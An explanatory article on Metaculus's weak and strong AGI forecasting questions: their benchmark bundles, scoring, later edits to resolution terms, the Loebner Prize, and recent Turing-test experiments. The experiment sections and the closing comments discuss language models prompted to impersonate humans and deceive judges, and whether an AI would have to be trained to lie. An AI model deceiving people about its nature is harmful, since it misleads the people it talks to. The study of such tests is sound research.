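# Bundled benchmark tests as the definition of AGI in forecasting questions

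## What a bundled AGI question is and how it is settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for a machine that can reason and solve problems across the range of tasks people handle, unlike a program that does one job, such as playing chess or translating text. The press often reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and some of the most quoted come from Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers predict future events. Scoring such a forecast requires a definition of what counts as AGI. In Metaculus's two main questions on AGI, the event has happened once a single AI system can pass four named tests. Such a list of tests is a bundle, and each test in it is a component.

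The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. It bundles a conversation test, a set of pronoun puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an Atari video game. The strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), opened in August 2020. It bundles a harder conversation test, a robotic assembly job, a broad knowledge exam and a programming exam. Both were still open on 26 October 2026, when Metaculus counted about 1,800 forecasters on the weak question and 1,900 on the strong one.

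### Why forecasters wanted a list

Early in his research on prediction, the political scientist Philip Tetlock noticed that many experts speak vaguely and rarely have to answer for it (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). A warning that some country may soon face a currency crisis sounds authoritative, but it leaves open what counts as a currency crisis and how soon one might happen. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait.

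Parallel Forecast's guide for people who write forecasting questions, *Best practices for question writing*, gives "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term. Even people who agreed that it means AI that matches humans at most tasks could dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out. This ambiguity affects judgments of whether AGI has arrived. In 2026 the consultancy Forrester announced, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that OpenAI's Astra model had met the definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier, although neither Metaculus question had resolved.

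One alternative is to leave the term vague and let experts decide whether it applies. On Manifold, a site where users bet play money, the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would pay out on "yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One commenter refused to bet, saying that industry experts are biased. Another still relied on Metaculus's list, citing its Atari game and its requirement of a unified system as the reason for betting on "no".

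The case for tests appears in the original text of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. The question's author hoped a forecasting community could narrow this spread. Since AGI is "rather difficult to precisely define", the author wanted a definition more closely tied to established benchmarks. The author thought this arguably set a somewhat lower bar than another Metaculus question, about human-machine parity in a single adversarial test.

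A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks suit forecasting questions well because laboratories publish scores unprompted, a human score is often available for comparison, and forecasters can use the trend to estimate when scores will reach a given threshold. Combining several benchmarks also guards against the objection that a narrow program might master any one of them.

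Benchmarks become saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker recalls that it used to be very easy to build a benchmark on which models started at zero, and that around the time of GPT-4 models could suddenly do the easier question-answering tasks. A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for ranking models, but it can still work as part of a bundle, where a system only has to pass a fixed threshold. However, researchers tend to stop running saturated tests, and then nobody publishes a score for the newest system.

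### The eight tests

Both bundles contain a Turing test, in which a machine poses as a person in conversation and judges try to tell it apart from real people. How difficult the test is depends heavily on how hard the judges try. The strong question uses an adversarial Turing test, in which the organisers instruct the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to expose the machine.

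| Question | Component | Threshold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | Pass reliably | A test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs |
| Weak | Winograd schemas: sentences in which common sense has to settle what a pronoun refers to | 90% or more | A robust version, such as the Winogrande set, or a comparable set on which people score at least 90% |
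| Weak | Mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 75th percentile of that year's students (600 points in 2016) | The full section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020, from images of the pages alone |
| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms | Learn from the screen and the standard controls, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |
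| Strong | Adversarial Turing test | Pass reliably over two hours | Participants can send text, images and audio; one demonstration of this or a sufficiently similar test is enough, if Metaculus's administrators think the test well designed |
| Strong | Robotic assembly | Satisfactorily assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 (the kit of about 2021) or an equivalent | The system works autonomously, with suitable actuators and human-readable instructions; one demonstration of this or something sufficiently similar is enough |
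| Strong | Knowledge exam by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU | At least 90% mean accuracy | The mean runs across all tasks in the dataset |
| Strong | APPS, a programming exam | At least 90% strict accuracy | Interview-level problems; the system gets one answer per problem, with no choosing the best of several |

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the strong question's text as of March 2026, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the question, gives the programming test in full. Older wording was stricter in places. The weak question once required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and the strong question once required at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge exam.

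The two questions also use different humans as a reference. According to the original text, a typical college-educated person should find all four weak tests easy. The strong question requires only that at least some humans can complete each test, which is a much looser standard, as few people would score 90% on an exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. A unity clause in both questions requires one integrated system to pass every component, so that a developer cannot combine four specialised programs and claim to have met the requirements. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam answer or report its progress during the game or the assembly.

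### How individual guesses become a date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. (Aguirre is presumably the "Anthony" who wrote the weak question.) Staff write many of the questions, but any user can propose one, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. Administrators can change a question's terms after it opens, but the platform strongly discourages this because people have already made forecasts based on the old terms.

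Anyone can sign up and forecast. The main difference from a betting market is that forecasters compete for scores instead of staking money. The scoring rule determines whether they do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster's score equalled the probability she gave to whatever happened, a naive rule that Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses as a cautionary example. If she believes an event is 80% likely and reports a probability *q*, she expects to score 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.6*q*. That is largest at *q* = 1, so she does best by reporting 100%. Under a "proper" rule, she does best by reporting what she believes. The logarithm of the probability is one such rule, because her expected score, 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), is largest at *q* = 0.8.

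On a question about a date, forecasters use sliders to draw a curve over the calendar that is higher where they think the event is more likely, and they can combine up to five separate humps. Metaculus then pools the curves into the community prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, numbers the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. This heavily favours recent forecasts: if all 1,900 forecasts on the strong question were still standing, the newest 60 or so would carry half of the total weight. A few dozen people who update after a piece of news can therefore shift the published date considerably, even if no one else does.

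Metaculus also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This is a sensible way to remove stale forecasts from most questions, but the weak question closes on 1 January 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. A forecast made in 2020 and never updated would by default stay in the pool until 2038.

The figure that newspapers quote is the median of the pooled curve, the date that splits its probability in half. Metaculus also shows a middle-half range, which runs from the date with a quarter of the probability before it to the date with a quarter after it. On 26 October 2026 the weak question's median was 3 September 2027, with a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. By construction, the crowd gives even odds that the answer falls outside this range, so it should not be read as a margin of error that almost surely contains the answer.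 Some of the probability can also fall beyond the last date on the scale. In August 2025 the strong question's forecasters together put 1.4% on dates after 2199, a share that also has to cover "never".

The lower end of the weak question's range was already in the past when Metaculus displayed it. This is not necessarily an error, because the question resolves to the date on which a qualifying system and its capabilities first became public, and the ruling that the system qualifies may come long afterwards. A forecaster can reasonably put some probability on past dates, suspecting that such a system already exists. Some of that probability may instead come from people who made their forecasts years ago and never updated them, and the published range does not separate the two groups.

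It is harder to say how far to trust the result. Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that events the community gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is Metaculus's account of its own record, though the record is public. The record covers only settled questions, mostly about events a few months or years away, so it won't include the two AGI questions until somebody settles them.

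### How a question ends

Metaculus resolves a question by declaring its answer, and then scores the forecasts. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they work from the resolution criteria, the written conditions on the question's page. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, because if two people can read them carefully and expect different resolutions, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. The background text and the title do not normally count. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the title should still match the resolution conditions, and moderators follow an approval checklist that includes confirming that the title makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria. It is debatable whether the AGI questions pass that check, since their titles refer to a "general AI system" while forecasters are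 scored on the results of tests that include solving pronoun puzzles and assembling a model Ferrari.

Ordinary words can be as ambiguous as grand ones. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By late 2021 nobody could say who had won, because the terms did not make clear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant. The parties needed an arbiter.

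Metaculus can close a question without an answer in two ways, and in both cases the forecasts go unscored. A question resolves as ambiguous when the facts are unclear. For example, one question asked whether 100 Russian soldiers would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. That many probably did, but there was no clear evidence. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is defective. A question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" had this problem, because researchers use the word in different senses and the criteria did not pick one. It was officially resolved as ambiguous, however, because annulment became a separate category only in April 2023.

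Questions about AI benchmarks can also resolve ambiguously or late. One that romeodean (2024) wrote about InterCode Bash, a test of command-line programming, closed at the end of 2024 and resolved as ambiguous the next day. Another, which Metaculus opened in August 2022, was about how well the best systems would do on the easier problems of APPS, the programming exam that the strong question also uses. It was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

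The AGI questions close at the very end of the next century, so the administrators can leave them open if nobody runs one of the tests. They can also settle a question without a test result. Under the criteria, a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass is enough, and a panel of the question's author and two AI experts can also decide.

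## How the lists of tests were chosen and rewritten

On 1 December 2016, about three years before the weak question opened, its author posted a forerunner on the same site, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016). It relies on a single test, in which three expert interviewers question a machine and three humans over an electronic link for two hours. The humans are graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading research universities. All four candidates get the same questions, which the interviewers design to give the humans an advantage, and all four can use the internet. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reuses the wording with an earlier deadline.

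A machine that matched its human rivals in such an exam would have shown broad ability, because the interviewers could ask about anything. But somebody has to stage the exam, and nobody has an obvious reason to. When Anthony opened the weak question on 18 January 2020, its background text mentioned the parity question as a treatment of "a similar issue" and then turned to benchmarks. Of the four tests in the weak question, a laboratory can run all but the conversation test by itself, without interviewers or human rivals.

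### Why these four tests

The original background text on Metaculus explains why the author wanted benchmarks, but the only reason it gives for picking these four is that they are easy for a college-educated person. It contrasts narrow programs, which were already handling speech recognition, translation and even driving, with the general-purpose reasoning that people use across tasks, which "has remained elusive". It also cites a second expert survey, in which the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2040 to well past 2100.

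The fine print required the pronoun puzzles to come from a "robust" set, presumably so that a program could not exploit accidental patterns in the sentences. The old limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data did not apply to other collections of mathematics problems, which were "fair game" if they were arguably distinct from the SAT.

That limit and the 100-hour cap on the Atari game both restrict how much practice the system gets. A program that has trained on every published SAT exam can score well by recalling similar problems, whereas one that has seen only nine has to work out more of the answers. The original list therefore measured whether a system could do the tasks and, for two of them, how much experience it needed first. How much experience a system needs is closer to what many people mean by general intelligence, but much harder to verify from outside a laboratory.

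Metaculus users were already familiar with at least one of the tests. The text links the Atari requirement to a "closely-related question" on the site, where forecasters could look for a view on that requirement alone.

### The weak question gets its name

Under its original title, the weak question asked when "the first Artificial General Intelligence system" would be devised, tested and publicly known of, and its criteria defined "an artificial general intelligence". A copy from March 2023, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has the new title, and its criteria define only an "AI system". The wording of the four tests, including the limit on SAT exams, is the same in both versions.

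The new name probably dates from before June 2022. The essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, which was circulating by the start of that month, refers to "a weak-AGI question".

The most likely reason for the change is that the old title misled people. While Matthew Barnett's strong question was still in draft, forecasters were warning each other that Metaculus's criteria for AGI differed a lot from the usual meaning of the term, and that it was unclear how many people had read them. Barnett's question then gave the site a second, harder definition, so it was useful to give the first a different name.

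The new title didn't change how hard the tests were, so forecasters who had relied on the criteria had no reason to change their dates. Anyone who had gone by the old title and predicted when AGI, as they understood the term, would arrive now had good reason to choose an earlier date. The change should also have helped outsiders who read only the title.

### Dropping the limit on SAT exams

Removing the SAT limit was a substantive change. The limit was still there in March 2023 but was gone by February 2026.

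The limit was a reasonable guard against memorisation when the author wrote it in 2020. It fits large language models badly, because developers train them on huge amounts of web text, where old SAT papers and worked solutions are easy to find. A developer would struggle to show that a model had trained on fewer than ten papers, and most leading models had probably trained on many more. A strict reading of the old text could have disqualified a model with a perfect score.

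Without the limit, the component requires only a score on an exam read from page images, which is far easier to achieve and to check. There is a decent case for the edit, since a question with a condition nobody can verify may resolve ambiguously. But the edit also removed one of the two restrictions on practice, so only the Atari game now tests how quickly a system learns.

### Barnett's harder list

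Barnett had been writing questions about Turing tests for some months before the strong question opened in August 2020. In May he posted *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), about a public bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He took comments on a draft of the strong question. One forecaster who helped with it thought the Atari game was an important part of the weak question, which would be far from AGI without it. Barnett's list has no video game, and its nearest equivalent is the assembly task, where the system has to act on physical objects.

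Barnett took much of the strong question's structure from the weak question. His unity clause, as Manifold reproduces it, is nearly identical to Anthony's, with "a Q&A task" in place of the SAT problem and "model assembly" in place of videogame play. He also kept the panel of the question's author and two AI experts, but made its vote a separate way to resolve the question, whereas in the weak question the panel votes if people dispute whether a system qualifies.

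The conversation test looks more like the 2016 parity exam. Both last two hours, allow images and sound as well as text, and require questions designed to favor the humans. The strong question drops the requirement that the humans be graduate students in three named subjects. In effect, Barnett put a looser version of the older exam into Anthony's framework and added three tests of other abilities.

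### The strong question cannot have opened with its present text

The current wording of the strong question refers to things that did not exist when the question opened. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published their knowledge exam, MMLU, in September 2020 and their programming exam, APPS, in 2021. The model car is a "circa-2021" kit. At least three of the four components must therefore have taken their current form after forecasting had started.

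The knowledge exam could have been added to the list quite early. Metaculus opened a separate question about it, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), on 28 September 2020, so users of the site knew of the dataset within weeks of its release. The programming exam must have been added later.

The list was probably complete by around mid-2022. A forum post discussed under the heading *Barnettian AGI* collected testable definitions of AGI, including one taken "almost word-for-word" from Barnett's question. The post's notes include the provision that an equivalent of the model car is acceptable and the APPS paper's rule against choosing the best of several answers. They also cite Anthony's question as the source of another definition.

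It is uncertain which knowledge and programming tests, if any, the strong question used in August 2020, but the first forecasters cannot have based their dates on MMLU or APPS scores.

At least some of the rewriting seems to have been meant to remove ambiguity. According to *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, "the AGI question" on Metaculus had major ambiguities that could have prevented it from resolving, and Barnett proposed ways to clarify them. The proposals seem to have concerned the conversation test and the assembly job, since forecasters were circulating replacement wordings for those two components. Under these wordings, a single demonstration was enough, even if it was only "sufficiently similar" to the test described.

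Both provisions remain in the current text, and both make the question easier to settle. The criteria still say that the system must "reliably" pass the conversation test, which would normally mean passing it repeatedly. But they accept a single demonstration, which greatly reduces the evidence a developer has to produce.

One critic of the proposed wording imagined a test that technically did not count because it ran for an hour and fifty minutes without audio. The allowance for "sufficiently similar" tests would presumably cover that case, but somebody has to decide which tests are similar enough. The circulated version required only that the test be "well-designed", and the current version adds that Metaculus's administrators decide whether it is. Naming a judge is an improvement, though it also means that forecasters have to predict how the administrators will use their discretion.

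### Dropping the floor on the knowledge exam

The strong question used to require a score of at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge exam, as well as a mean of 90%. By February 2026 it required only the mean. Manifold's mirror of the question still has both requirements, as does a forecasting blog post that Longterm Wiki copied. The post dates from the period of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

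The edit therefore probably happened in 2025 or very early in 2026. Someone also added a link for the model car on or after 9 January 2025, because the link in Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy leads to a web page archived on that day. That change may or may not have been part of the same revision.

A floor and a mean measure different things. The exam has 57 subjects. Suppose a system scores 95% in most of them but only 50% in *k* of them. With every subject counting equally, its mean is

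(50*k* + 95(57 − *k*)) / 57,

which stays at or above 90 as long as *k* is no more than 6. Under the current rule, then, a system could get half the answers wrong in six subjects and still pass. Under the old rule a score of 74% in one subject would have sunk it, however well it did in the other 56. Conversely, a system that scored 80% in every subject would have cleared the floor and failed on the mean.

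The floor was arguably the more relevant condition for a question about general intelligence, because it excluded systems with large gaps. The argument for dropping it is practical. Developers usually publish the mean but not the scores for individual subjects, so an administrator applying the old rule might have had to find 57 separate results for the right model. A single subject with badly written questions or a faulty answer key could also have delayed the resolution of the entire question. The edit made the component easier to pass and probably easier to judge.

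### What happens to forecasts made under older wording

Someone who forecast on the strong question in 2021 may have expected the weakest subject on the knowledge exam to delay resolution by years. Removing the floor on subject scores makes an earlier resolution more likely. If she never updates her forecast, Metaculus will eventually score it against a date reached under easier rules than the ones she read. The same applies to anyone who chose a late date for the weak question because of the limit on SAT exams. People who visit often can adjust their forecasts, so these edits mostly penalise those who forecast once and leave.

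The effect on the published median is much smaller because Metaculus gives more weight to newer forecasts. If all of the roughly 1,800 forecasts on the weak question were still active, the older half would together carry about three millionths of the total weight. The current median therefore depends almost entirely on people who forecast recently, who at least had the chance to read the current text.

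A chart of the median forecast from 2020 to 2026 combines answers to several versions of each question, so part of any move towards earlier dates could come from easier terms instead of faster progress in AI. Nobody can separate the two from the chart alone, but most of the known edits made the questions easier. Removing the SAT limit and removing the subject floor each made a component easier to pass, and accepting one demonstration made a pass easier to establish. Whether adding MMLU and APPS made the strong question harder or easier depends on what they replaced.

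### Barnett's replacement question

Barnett eventually left the old terms alone and opened a new question. In the *Barnettian AGI* discussion, he said that he was delighted to see his definition cited but that "this operationalization is out of date". He was referring to the strong question's list of tests, which served as a concrete, checkable stand-in for the vague idea of AGI. He pointed readers to the new question, whose definition he considered clearer and more thorough.

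The new question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022), opened on 19 July 2022. It consists of a single two-hour conversation test, with no exams or car assembly. Most of the text defines its terms, including who can serve as a judge and what counts as a pass. The format is close to that of the 2016 parity question, which also relied on a single open-ended examination by experts. Judges can still set mathematics or programming problems during the conversation, so Barnett lost less breadth than the shorter list suggests, but he gave up any check on whether the system can handle physical objects.

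Opening a new question was fairer to existing forecasters than rewriting the old one again, because their forecasts kept their meaning. But most of them stayed with the strong question, which had about 1,800 forecasters in March 2026, years after its author had called it out of date, while the replacement has attracted about 175.

Samotsvety (2023), an influential team of forecasters, built its definition of AGI on Barnett's new test when it met on 21 January 2023 to update its AGI forecasts at Epoch's request. The team made the test harder by requiring the machine to pass against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Barnett's question resolves when a credible document reports that an AI has passed, whereas Samotsvety forecast when someone would develop a system capable of passing. That date does not depend on anyone running the test, but if nobody ran it, people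 could disagree for years about whether such a system already existed.

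## The conversation tests: the Loebner silver medal and the two-hour Turing test

The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, argues that the conversation test is the hardest of the weak question's four components because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point in a chatbot can spend the rest of the conversation on it, whereas an exam doesn't adapt to whoever takes it.

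### The Loebner Prize

The weak question takes its standard from a contest that Hugh Loebner, an American business owner, agreed in 1990 to fund. According to the contest's home page, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, he pledged a gold medal and $100,000 for the first computer whose responses were indistinguishable from a human's. The contest first ran in 1991. Each year the most human-like entry won a bronze medal, however poor it was.

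The silver medal came with $25,000 and did have an absolute standard. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program had to fool half the judges in typed conversation to win silver, and also had to look and sound like a person to win gold. IOL's 2008 news report *UK university holds AI test* gives the same pass mark for silver. However, a judge's account of the 2014 contest, Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, puts it at three of the four judges. The organisers may have changed the rule, or the judge may have misremembered it.

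With only four judges, the difference matters. Suppose a program is so convincing that each judge can only guess, and therefore picks it as the human with probability 1/2. Its chance of fooling at least two of the four is

(6 + 4 + 1)/16 = 11/16,

or about 69%. Its chance of fooling at least three is 5/16, or about 31%. So even a perfect impostor would often miss the medal. A mediocre program could also get lucky: one that fools each judge 30% of the time has about a 35% chance of fooling at least two. A single contest is thin evidence either way, which is a good reason for the weak question to require that a system pass "reliably".

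The organisers changed the length of the conversations several times. Judges had five minutes with each contestant in 2003, more than 20 minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes again in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010. The 2018 final had four judges, four programs and four hidden humans. In each of four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes typing to one program and one human at the same time. Each program therefore faced 100 minutes of questioning in total, but each judge had only 25 minutes to divide between the program and a human.

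### Why nobody won the silver medal

In 2008 a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges, half the number required for a silver medal, and the conversations lasted only five minutes. Elbot relied partly on jokes. IOL reported that it told one judge it had poured milk over its breakfast instead of oil, and that the breakfast had rusted before it could eat it. In 2015 the programs fooled no judges. Rory Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, found it easy to tell the programs from the people. According to Bletchley Park Podcast's *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2015), he soon stumped the programs by talking about his dog, Cabbage, and the slugs in his vegetable garden.

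The entries were still weak in 2018. The organisers chose that year's finalists with a fixed quiz of 20 questions, and *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) lists the answers and marks. Each answer earned up to two points, so the maximum was presumably 40. The best program scored 27, and Mitsuku, which went on to win the bronze medal, scored 25. When asked for the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 90 and 30 degrees, Mitsuku replied that Earth is the third planet.

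The contest's format changed substantially in September 2019, when AISB, the British AI society that had run it since 2014, made it part of a public event at Swansea University. AISB's *Loebner Prize Archives* (2019) describes an exhibition of 17 chatbots, in which Mitsuku won again. Visitors knew they were talking to programs, and there were no hidden humans for comparison. The contest has not run since.

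The weak question opened four months after the Swansea event, when the test it names no longer existed. The contest also ended too early for any of the large language models behind today's chatbots to compete for the medal. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as ambiguous.

### What counts as a test "of the type"

Metaculus's administrators take the weak question's phrase "of the type that would win" the medal to mean "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", which rules out judges with little or no knowledge of the field. They based this reading on their observation that chatbots in past Loebner transcripts had faced Winograd schemas, the bundle's pronoun puzzles.

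This is a sensible standard, but the transcripts only weakly support it. In 2018, at least, the selection quiz included two Winograd questions. The organisers wrote the quiz in advance and allowed no follow-up. One question in Martin's transcripts says that someone went to the toilet during a film because "it was too long", and asks what was too long. Momo, the only program that answered both Winograd questions correctly, finished eighth of eleven. The organisers also did not penalise programs for admitting what they were. A program called Arckon got full marks for replying that it had no legs because it was a program.

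The judges in the finals were a mixed group, which in 2014 consisted of two computer scientists, a psychology lecturer and the television presenter James May. The administrators' standard is therefore arguably stricter than the contest was in practice, though it is presumably closer to what someone writing a question about AGI would have wanted.

The interpretation doesn't settle the number of judges, the length of the conversations, the pass mark or how much the judges may know about the hidden humans. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* points out that a program would have a much harder time if the judges already knew the people it was competing against.

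### The two-hour tests

The strong question is more explicit about length and media. In Manifold's copy of the criteria, participants send messages and files "as is done in ordinary text messaging applications". This apparently excludes live calls and video, but a judge could still request a photo of the participant's desk, then another from the opposite side, then a voice message about something in the picture. The machine would have to keep its fabricated surroundings and its voice consistent for two hours.

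The criteria are vague on other points. They don't require the judges to know anything about AI, and they don't specify the number of judges or a pass mark. A test in which three members of the public failed to identify the machine might count, if Metaculus's administrators thought it was well designed.

Barnett's replacement question fills most of these gaps by defining each word in the phrase "long, informed, adversarial Turing test":

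- **Long:** the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed:** every judge and every human participant has an expert-level understanding of current AI systems and the ways they fail.
- **Adversarial:** the judges try their best to unmask the AI, and the human participants try their best to show that they are human.
- **Pass:** at least half the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

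The pass mark is more lenient than it looks. Suppose there are five human participants, so that 20% of them is one person. A judge then counts in the machine's favour unless she ranks it below all five, which would happen only one time in six if she were guessing. The machine passes as long as no more than half the judges rank it last, so it could pass even if they did so three times as often as chance would predict. With four judges, a machine that nobody could tell from a human would pass about 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the Loebner medal.

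The test is therefore hard because of its judges and its length, and the pass mark mostly keeps a machine from failing by chance. Barnett sets much stricter requirements for judges than the strong question does, but looser ones for media. He allows any format that includes natural language, so a text-only test would qualify. In an October 2025 copy of the question, the median Metaculus forecast for passing was May 2029.

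The length requirement is still ambiguous, because two hours with "judges" could mean two hours with each judge or two hours shared among them. If the judges can share the two hours, the 2018 Loebner final was only 20 minutes too short. If each judge needs two hours, the test is several times longer and more expensive.

### What the experiments found

The best-known recent experiment is a three-party test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego reported in 2025. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. The participants were undergraduates and people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B 56% of the time, compared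 with the 50% expected from guessing.

Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that without those instructions, the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human fell to 36%, and LLaMA's rate fell to 38%. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Judges took it for the human 23% of the time, which suggests that many of them were not very good at telling people from machines.

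In the pair's earlier two-party tests, each judge talked to one hidden partner and decided whether it was human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that their best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4 passed in 54% of games and real people in 67%. The 2024 title somewhat overstates the result, since GPT-4 still convinced judges less often than people did. The three-party result was stronger because judges chose GPT-4.5 over an actual person in a direct comparison.

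Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) criticize the three-party experiment on several grounds in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. Conversations lasted a median of about 4.2 minutes and had a median of about eight messages, counting both sides. Judges earned no bonus for a correct answer. Participants switched between judging and being judged, which may have confused them. Rahimov and colleagues also argue that no machine should score above 50% on a Turing test, and that a score below 50% for the human judges shows that the experimenters made a mistake.

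That last argument goes too far, because judges can do worse than chance if they rely on misleading cues, for instance by expecting a program to sound formal and well informed. But it shows why a score of 73% is weak evidence of how GPT-4.5 would do against skilled judges, because anyone who knew that score could have been right 73% of the time by reversing these judges' answers.

Rahimov and colleagues compared a simple and an enhanced version of the test. In the simple version, people recruited online chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always an AI. In the enhanced version, the judge had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side, participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and the judge and the human partner both earned a bonus if the judge was right. The same off-the-shelf model could pass the simple version but failed the enhanced one. Because the researchers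 changed the length, format and payment together, the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

The five-minute limit may have helped the programs. It probably goes back to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1950 that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that Turing never made this prediction a pass mark.

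Jones and Bergen later repeated their three-party test with 15-minute conversations. Temtsin and colleagues report that in 396 games with 205 participants, judges correctly identified LLaMA 44% of the time and GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, 41% of the time. Both models still passed as human more often than not. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had done in five minutes, but they are different models. LLaMA was tested at both lengths and passed as human 56% of the time in each, so tripling the time made no visible difference to amateur judges.

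Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got a very different result. They recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, excluding anyone from computer science or philosophy, and let each judge question a person and GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked. The median game took 12 minutes. Judges identified the program in 36 of 37 games. For comparison, the researchers also staged the party game on which Turing based his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges identified the man in only 16 of 37 of those games.

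The experiment was careful, but its result probably had more to do with GPT-4-Turbo and its instructions than with the time limit. The researchers had told the model to write formally and keep its answers to two sentences. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute test, GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, passed as human only 21% of the time when it wasn't told to play a character. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may generalise to other language models, but that is hard to reconcile with the 15-minute results for GPT-5.

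| Experiment | Format and length | Judges | Share of 25 minutes / two hours | How often the program passed as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Two-party, 5 minutes | Online volunteers | 20% / 4% | GPT-4: 54% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Three-party, 5 minutes | Undergraduates and online volunteers | 20% / 4% | GPT-4.5: 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | Three-party, 15 minutes | Online volunteers | 60% / 13% | GPT-5: 59%; LLaMA: 56% |
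| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced version | Three-party, 5 minutes | Online workers with a bonus for accuracy | 20% / 4% | The model failed |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Three-party, no limit (median 12 minutes) | University members without AI expertise | 48% / 10% | GPT-4-Turbo: 3% |

All of these conversations were in text, which is enough for the weak question, and the 15-minute test isn't much shorter than a Loebner round. The main obstacle for that question is the judges. Metaculus's administrators want them to be reasonably well informed, but these experiments mostly used members of the public. For the strong question, the conversations are also much too short and lack images and audio. For Barnett's version, the human participants would have to be experts too.

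It is unclear how much better expert judges would do. In their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were more accurate. But in the 2025 experiment, judges became less accurate over their eight rounds. Rahimov and colleagues think this may be because the judges faced a different model each time and carried over expectations from the last one. None of the experiments in the table used a panel of judges who study how such systems fail, and none tested a model newer than GPT-5, so they don't show whether the best current systems would pass with such a panel.

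### Refusing requests and knowing too much

A commercial chatbot can reveal that it is an AI even if it lacks no ability. One forum critic of the Metaculus questions observed that a judge can identify a mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons, because it will respond with a stiff lecture, and that this could remain true even of an AGI. Manifold's *AGI When?* market asks when an AI will be able to pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. One commenter there argued that a well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect because developers train their systems to behave better than people, and that building one that could pass might be foolish and dangerous. Another Manifold user predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires.

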